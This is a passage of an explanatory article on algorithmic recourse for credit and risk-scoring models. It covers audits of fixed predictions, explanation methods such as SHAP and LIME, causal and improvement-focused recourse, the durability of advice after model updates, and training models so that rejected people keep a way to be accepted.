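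- On HELOC, they treat an external risk score as immutable, although such scores normally respond to how people handle their debts.
- On the German data, they fix the size and length of the loan, although an applicant can usually ask to borrow less. The 2019 audit let people change both.
- On Give Me Some Credit, the listed rules allow a debt ratio to rise above 1 but not to fall back below it.

Each of these could make a prediction look fixed when it isn't. The comparison between tools is still informative, because every method was tested on the same people and models, but 22.2% is not a reliable estimate of the share of rejected borrowers whom a real lender shuts out. Kothari and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison of young and older adults, so their work doesn't show how large that gap would be with late payments fixed.

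### More complex models

Unlike the 2019 integer program, a reachable set works for any model, because the auditor only needs the model's predictions. The same sets can be used to audit many models. Kothari and colleagues also tested XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees. The table shows the share of rejected people with fixed predictions, with each model's AUC in brackets. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

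| | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% (0.788) | 22.3% (0.788) | 31.3% (0.785) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% (0.844) | 16.5% (0.844) | 0.2% (0.793) |
| German | 7.4% (0.760) | 7.1% (0.761) | 28.6% (0.794) |

The HELOC results strongly support the lesson of the 2019 credit card experiment. The three models are almost equally accurate, but the random forest leaves 31.3% of the people it rejects without recourse, against about 22% for the others. A lender could lower that share substantially by choosing a different model, with almost no loss of accuracy. Complexity does not always reduce recourse. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest gives almost everyone a way to be accepted, although it is also the least accurate model there.

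The table also shows that the 2019 baseline model for Give Me Some Credit was weak, with an AUC of 0.693. The logistic regression in the retest reached 0.844 on a differently processed version of the same data. This is another reason not to rely on the 2019 figures for young adults.

### Checking whole groups

Like the 2019 audit, reachable sets cover only the people an auditor checks. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead look for *confined regions*, ranges of feature values within which nobody has recourse. In the invented scorecard from earlier, everyone with a past default is in a confined region, because the best score any of them can reach is −0.5.

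Their method, ReVer, searches for the largest such region and for a proof that it is confined. The proof relies on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities has no solution, some way of scaling and adding them always produces an obvious contradiction. For applicant B, who needs 5.5 points and can gain at most 5, the contradiction is 5 ≥ 5.5. ReVer looks for a single contradiction that covers everyone in the region.

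Lawless and colleagues used ReVer to test how often person-by-person audits miss a problem. They divided the HELOC population into 155 groups by immutable features and checked the people from each group who appeared in the training data. In 37.4% of the groups, all of those people had recourse but some other possible member did not. The same was true of 12.0% of the 715 groups in Give Me Some Credit. Some of these possible members may have combinations of features that no real applicant has, so the figures reflect how often a person-by-person audit fails to guarantee recourse for a whole group, more than how many people are harmed.

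Because ReVer needs no personal data, outsiders can use it on any published linear score. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a Pennsylvania score that rates an offender's risk of committing another crime and counts anyone under five points as low-risk. They allowed every part of a person's criminal history to change and fixed only age and gender. ReVer found two groups, defined by age and gender, whom the score can never rate as low-risk. Ustun, Spangher and Liu had warned of this outcome in 2019.

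### Testing by sampling

ReVer is limited to linear classifiers, and reachable sets require features with a limited number of values. *Statistical Inference for Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) avoids both restrictions but gives an estimate instead of a certain answer. Its method randomly samples the combinations of feature values a person could reach and runs the model on each sample. The share that the model accepts is an estimate of the prediction's *responsiveness*. In the invented scorecard, six of the eight combinations that applicant A can reach lead to approval, so A's responsiveness is 75%. Applicant B's responsiveness is zero.

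A single acceptance is enough to prove that a person has recourse. If every sampled point fails, the conclusion depends on how many there were. Suppose that at least a share τ of a person's options would succeed. The chance that n random points all fail is then at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. An auditor who accepts a risk α of wrongly calling the person stuck therefore needs

n ≥ log α / log(1 − τ).

For τ = 1% and α = 5%, this gives 299 points. If all 299 fail, the auditor can reject at the 5% level the claim that at least 1% of the person's options would work.

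Cheon and colleagues checked the approach on the German data, where they could calculate the true answers. With 30 points per person and a threshold of 10%, the test raised a false alarm in 0.1% of cases and caught 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions. They then applied the 1% threshold to a model trained on records of 29,400 defendants from New York State, and found that 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend had "fixed" predictions. Age at release and a record of drug abuse were the main causes.

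"Fixed" is a weaker claim here than it was in 2019, because a person labeled "fixed" may still have one workable option among thousands. For example, an applicant might need to meet ten yes-or-no conditions at once, and be able to meet them all. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations succeeds, and 299 random points would miss it about three times in four, so the test would usually label this applicant "fixed". An integer program or a complete reachable set would find the combination that works. For a linear model, these exact methods remain the better choice whenever an auditor wants to say that someone has no recourse.

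## Does it help people to be told what to change?

Ustun and colleagues want adverse action notices to include flipsets. Credit bureaus such as TransUnion already offer something similar, an online simulator that lets people test how a change would affect their score. Ustun and colleagues discuss three drawbacks of their proposal.

An applicant may follow the advice but unknowingly cancel its effect, as applicant A would by taking out a fourth card. The lender could also list the features that must stay the same. It could also recommend a slightly larger change than necessary, to leave a margin.

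Flipsets also reveal part of the model. Ustun and colleagues mention a German campaign to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score by collecting information from the public. In their own credit card example, a single flipset shows that one more month with a zero balance lowers the required payment by $275, from $790 to $515, and that one less month of low spending lowers it by $15. These two rates are enough to predict the item that combines both changes, since 790 − 275 − 15 = 500, and the flipset lists $500. For a linear model with d numerical features, d exact points on the boundary between rejection and approval are generally enough to work out all the weights, up to a common scale. Ustun and colleagues suggest calculating how many actions someone would need to reconstruct a model, so that lenders can judge the risk.

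The most serious drawback is that the advice may get someone a loan they cannot repay, because a change can improve their score without improving their ability to repay. Both the borrower and the lender may then lose. Ustun and colleagues suggest showing only actions that are likely to improve repayment too. To do this, a lender would need to know what causes people to repay, which a predictive model does not provide.

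### How notices do without flipsets

Many lenders choose the reasons in their notices using software that scores how important each feature was. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the real one for people similar to the applicant, and uses the simple model's weights to score the features.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether such notices would help anyone get approved. They also proposed choosing features by a *responsiveness score*, the share of allowed changes to a single feature that reverse the decision. Applicant A in the invented scorecard can close one, two or three cards, and two of these options lead to approval, so the score for credit cards is 2/3. Opening a savings account always leads to approval, so the score for savings accounts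 is 1.

The tests used the same three data sets as the retest by Kothari and colleagues. Each notice listed up to four features. The percentages in the table are shares of the people whom a logistic regression rejected.

| | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could succeed by changing one feature | 41.0% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| SHAP names such a feature | 22.7% | 53.2% | 0.0% |
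| SHAP, actionable features only | 29.7% | 66.9% | 34.9% |
| LIME names such a feature | 7.3% | 34.5% | 8.3% |
| LIME, actionable features only | 23.2% | 44.0% | 40.6% |

On the HELOC data, 77.3% of SHAP notices and 92.7% of LIME notices named no feature that would reverse the decision if changed alone. A list of single features could have helped at most 41% of rejected people, because 22.2% had no recourse and another 36.8% had to change at least two features. SHAP helped only 55% of that 41%, and LIME helped 18%. On the German data, SHAP helped nobody, although almost three quarters of rejected people could have succeeded by changing one feature. Leaving out immutable features improved the notices, but they still missed many people who could have been helped.

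Notices that use the responsiveness score name a feature only if changing it by itself can reverse the decision, but on HELOC they would name no features for 59.0% of rejected people. A flipset can combine changes, so it could also help the 36.8% who need to change more than one feature.

Flipsets also give the size and direction of each change, and both can matter. Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on a version of Give Me Some Credit that kept income and similar features as plain numbers. One applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, could get approved by cutting this to 66% but not by cutting it to 55%. Another earned $4,100 a month and could get approved only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME notices named a feature that would lead to approval if the applicant changed it in the expected direction by any amount past some threshold. With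 a linear model, going further in the same direction can't undo an approval, because raising a feature always moves the score the same way. But a linear model can still favor a lower income if the weight on income has the wrong sign.

A flipset is better as an addition to the reasons in a notice than as a replacement for them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that reasons and advice serve different purposes. Reasons tell applicants what counted against them, which can expose discrimination even when the applicant can change nothing. Advice that covers only changeable features could hide that the decision depended mostly on an immutable one. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators instead. Under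 US law, though, those people would still be entitled to reasons.

### What the field owes to the paper

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already suggested offering several alternatives, and calculating changes in income and career together to keep the result realistic. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) credits Ustun and colleagues with first turning counterfactual explanations into actions a person could take. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2017 paper as foundational and the 2019 paper as building on it.

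The search for a smallest change dates from 2017. The 2019 paper seems to deserve credit for adding the action set, the question of whether any allowed change exists, and a way to measure how difficult the changes are across a population. Many later researchers keep this framework but question its assumptions. The experiments described below all use records of real people or simulated people, so they show what would happen if people followed the advice, but not how many would manage to follow it.

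### Advice and the rest of a person's life

A person can often change a feature through several different actions, and some of these also change other features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who needs a higher income. They could ask for a raise, work more hours or find a better-paid job, but a new job would reset their length of employment, which may lose them the points they gained. The best action also depends on timing. If the applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job six more months, and the raise would take six months of grueling work, they should wait.

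Advice can also conflict with an applicant's other goals. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not follow advice to stay in the old one. And because loans come with different interest rates, a lender could recommend the changes that lead to its most profitable loan without mentioning those that would qualify the applicant for a cheaper one.

Barocas and colleagues also object to comparing features by how their values are distributed. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, but neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for a particular applicant. The percentile-based cost functions in the 2019 paper have this weakness.

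One reply is to offer several options, as a flipset does, and let applicants choose, since they know their own circumstances. But each extra option reveals more of the model. A lender could instead tailor its advice by collecting information about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to give them more control. Offering options seems clearly better for applicants, but a lender could still select options that suit itself.

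### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues argue that advice should take account of the effects one change has on other features. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. If the features were independent, they would need $5,000 more in the bank or a raise of $25,000. But suppose people in this population save 30% of their salary. The method then works in three steps:

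1. It works out what the savings rule leaves unexplained. The rule predicts a balance of $22,500, so this applicant has $2,500 from other sources.
2. It changes the salary, say to $85,000.
3. It recalculates the balance as 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

They also tested the method on 50 rejected applicants in the German credit data, using only gender, age, loan amount and loan length. Following advice that ignored causal links required 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. For example, the advice for a 32-year-old man under the older approach was to wait six years. Under the causal method, it was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan.

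Karimi and colleagues prove that if the causal model is correct, following their advice never takes more effort than following advice that ignores the model, so the experiment only estimates the size of the difference. That estimate relies on causal equations that they fitted to the same data by linear regression. If those equations are wrong, the reduction in effort may not be real.

The causal approach also helps with features that a person can influence but not set directly, which Karimi and colleagues call mutable but non-actionable. One example is the external risk score that Kothari and colleagues treated as immutable. Treating it as actionable would also be wrong, because a person might then be told to raise the score but not how to do so.

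### Getting approved without becoming a better risk

Even advice that gets the causal links between features right may not help a person repay a loan. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the outcome the model is meant to predict. For example, taking cough drops might change a screening model's prediction from Covid to no Covid without curing the infection.

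Their method recommends the cheapest action for which

P(good outcome | the person's features, the action) ≥ γ,

where γ is a level of confidence that the user chooses. They also show how to build a model that recognises the improvement. If it approves people above a predicted probability t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%. A stricter threshold of 0.8 would lower the guarantee to 75%.

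König and colleagues tested this on simulated people, for whom they knew the true causes. In one test, a model predicted programming skill from features such as a university degree and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier methods recommended only improving the GitHub profile, such as by adding more commits, which left people no better qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. In all three data sets where people could benefit from gaming the model, the earlier methods produced almost no improvement. But the new method's advice takes more effort to follow, and producing it requires causal knowledge that lenders rarely have.

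In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) argue that recourse can make a model less accurate even when people actually improve, because the easiest change brings a person only as far as the model's decision boundary, where the outcome is most uncertain.

In their simplest example, half of all applicants would repay. The best possible classifier approves half of them and is wrong about 12% of the time (the paper rounds this to 0.1). Then every rejected person moves to the boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50%, and the model approves them all. Half of these people default, which is 25% of all applicants. Another 6% were approved from the start and default, so the total error is 31%. If people changed their features without becoming more likely to repay, the error would be 50%.

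Results on real data were less consistent. On a census data set, under one method of generating advice, the error of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30%, but the error of a boosted-tree model fell from 15% to 5%. Results on credit data were too noisy to support a conclusion. Fokkema and colleagues had to use a separate model to estimate how people's outcomes would change.

They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial, but this depends on judging it by accuracy alone. In the simple example, recourse raises the share of people who would repay a loan from 50% to about 69%, which is a real gain. It also raises the share who get a loan and default from 6% to 31%, which few lenders could accept. The theorem assumes that people at the boundary are as likely to default as to repay, but many lenders are stricter. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, its predictions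 are accurate, and its advice leads to real improvement. Then only one in five of the people who just reach the boundary will default. If 30% of the people it rejects would have repaid, rejecting them all is wrong 30% of the time and approving them after they improve is wrong 20% of the time, so recourse would reduce the error.

A lender might also anticipate the advice and raise its standard until only the people it would have approved anyway can get a loan. Fokkema and colleagues show that this can lower the error if people truly improve, because some borrowers become safer before they get their loans. If they do not improve, their extra work brings no benefit.

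### When the model changes first

Following advice takes time, and lenders regularly retrain their models. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that earlier advice can become invalid when a model is updated to reflect changes over time, differences between places or corrections to the data. They also proved a trade-off between making advice easy to follow and making it likely to remain valid after an update.

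In the invented scorecard, opening a savings account gives applicant A a score of 0.5, just above the passing score of 0. If the lender raises the passing score to 1 before A reapplies, A fails. Opening the account and also closing one card gives a score of 1.5, which still passes. The option with both changes, which seemed redundant in A's flipset, therefore gives A a margin of safety.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) presents a method called ROAR that builds in such a margin by looking for changes that would still work after the model shifts. The paper also proves a limit on how much harder the changes become as a result.

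According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell instead proposed a legal solution, treating the advice as a promise so that a lender must approve anyone who follows it, even if the model has changed. König and colleagues object that if the advice does not lead to real improvement, the lender would have to approve people it should reject. In their experiments, advice that gamed the original model rarely worked on other models with similar accuracy, while advice that led to improvement nearly always did.

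Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano made a philosophical case for recourse in 2020. According to Karimi and colleagues, the two define recourse as a systematic way of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, and argue that it supports trust and "temporally extended agency", roughly the ability to act on plans over time. The durability of advice also matters to this argument, because applicants cannot plan around advice that may expire without warning.

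Even if the model stays the same, advice can fail when applicants compete for a limited number of places. Ceccon and colleagues give an example with four applicants for two places. The two with the highest scores get in, and the others are told they need a score of 0.51. Both reach it and reapply, but two new people also apply, and one of them scores higher. There are again only two places, so one of the people who followed the advice is still rejected. Ceccon and colleagues propose a program that learns, by trial and error on simulated applicants, how far above the current cut-off to aim so that the advice stays valid for a set period. A higher target makes the advice more likely to stay valid, but fewer people can reach it.

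A lender may also have several equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for a change that works for all of them within a budget δ:

minimise over x′ the largest loss(h(x′), 1) among the models h, subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ δ.

Here x′ is the person's new set of features, and the loss is larger the further a model is from approving the person. The algorithm alternates between finding the best change for a weighted mix of the models and giving more weight to the models that this change satisfies least. In tests on one synthetic and five real data sets, a larger budget generally helped, while a more diverse set of models could make success much less likely. Sometimes no change would satisfy every model.

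### Training models to provide recourse

Instead of looking for advice after training, a developer can train the model to leave people a way to be accepted. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, do this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss(g(x), y) + λ × min over allowed changes δ of loss(g(x + δ), 1).

The first part of the training objective rewards accurate predictions, where g(x) is the model's score and y is the true outcome. The second part rewards the model if at least one allowed change would bring the person close to approval, and λ sets the weight of this part. After training, the developer chooses a threshold that guarantees, with high confidence, that at least a chosen share of people have recourse.

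Ross and colleagues report that this greatly improves recourse without noticeably reducing accuracy. However, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, fell from 0.697 to 0.636 on a census data set. It fell by 0.022 and 0.015 on two criminal justice data sets. The added term also rewards approval after a change whether or not the person would then repay, so the method does nothing to ensure that the change makes people more likely to repay.

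The guarantee counts everyone the model approves as having recourse, which makes it weaker than it may sound. If a lender rejects 10% of applicants and half of those have no way to be accepted, 95% of applicants still have recourse by this definition. A guarantee for the people who need recourse would have to cover rejected applicants separately.
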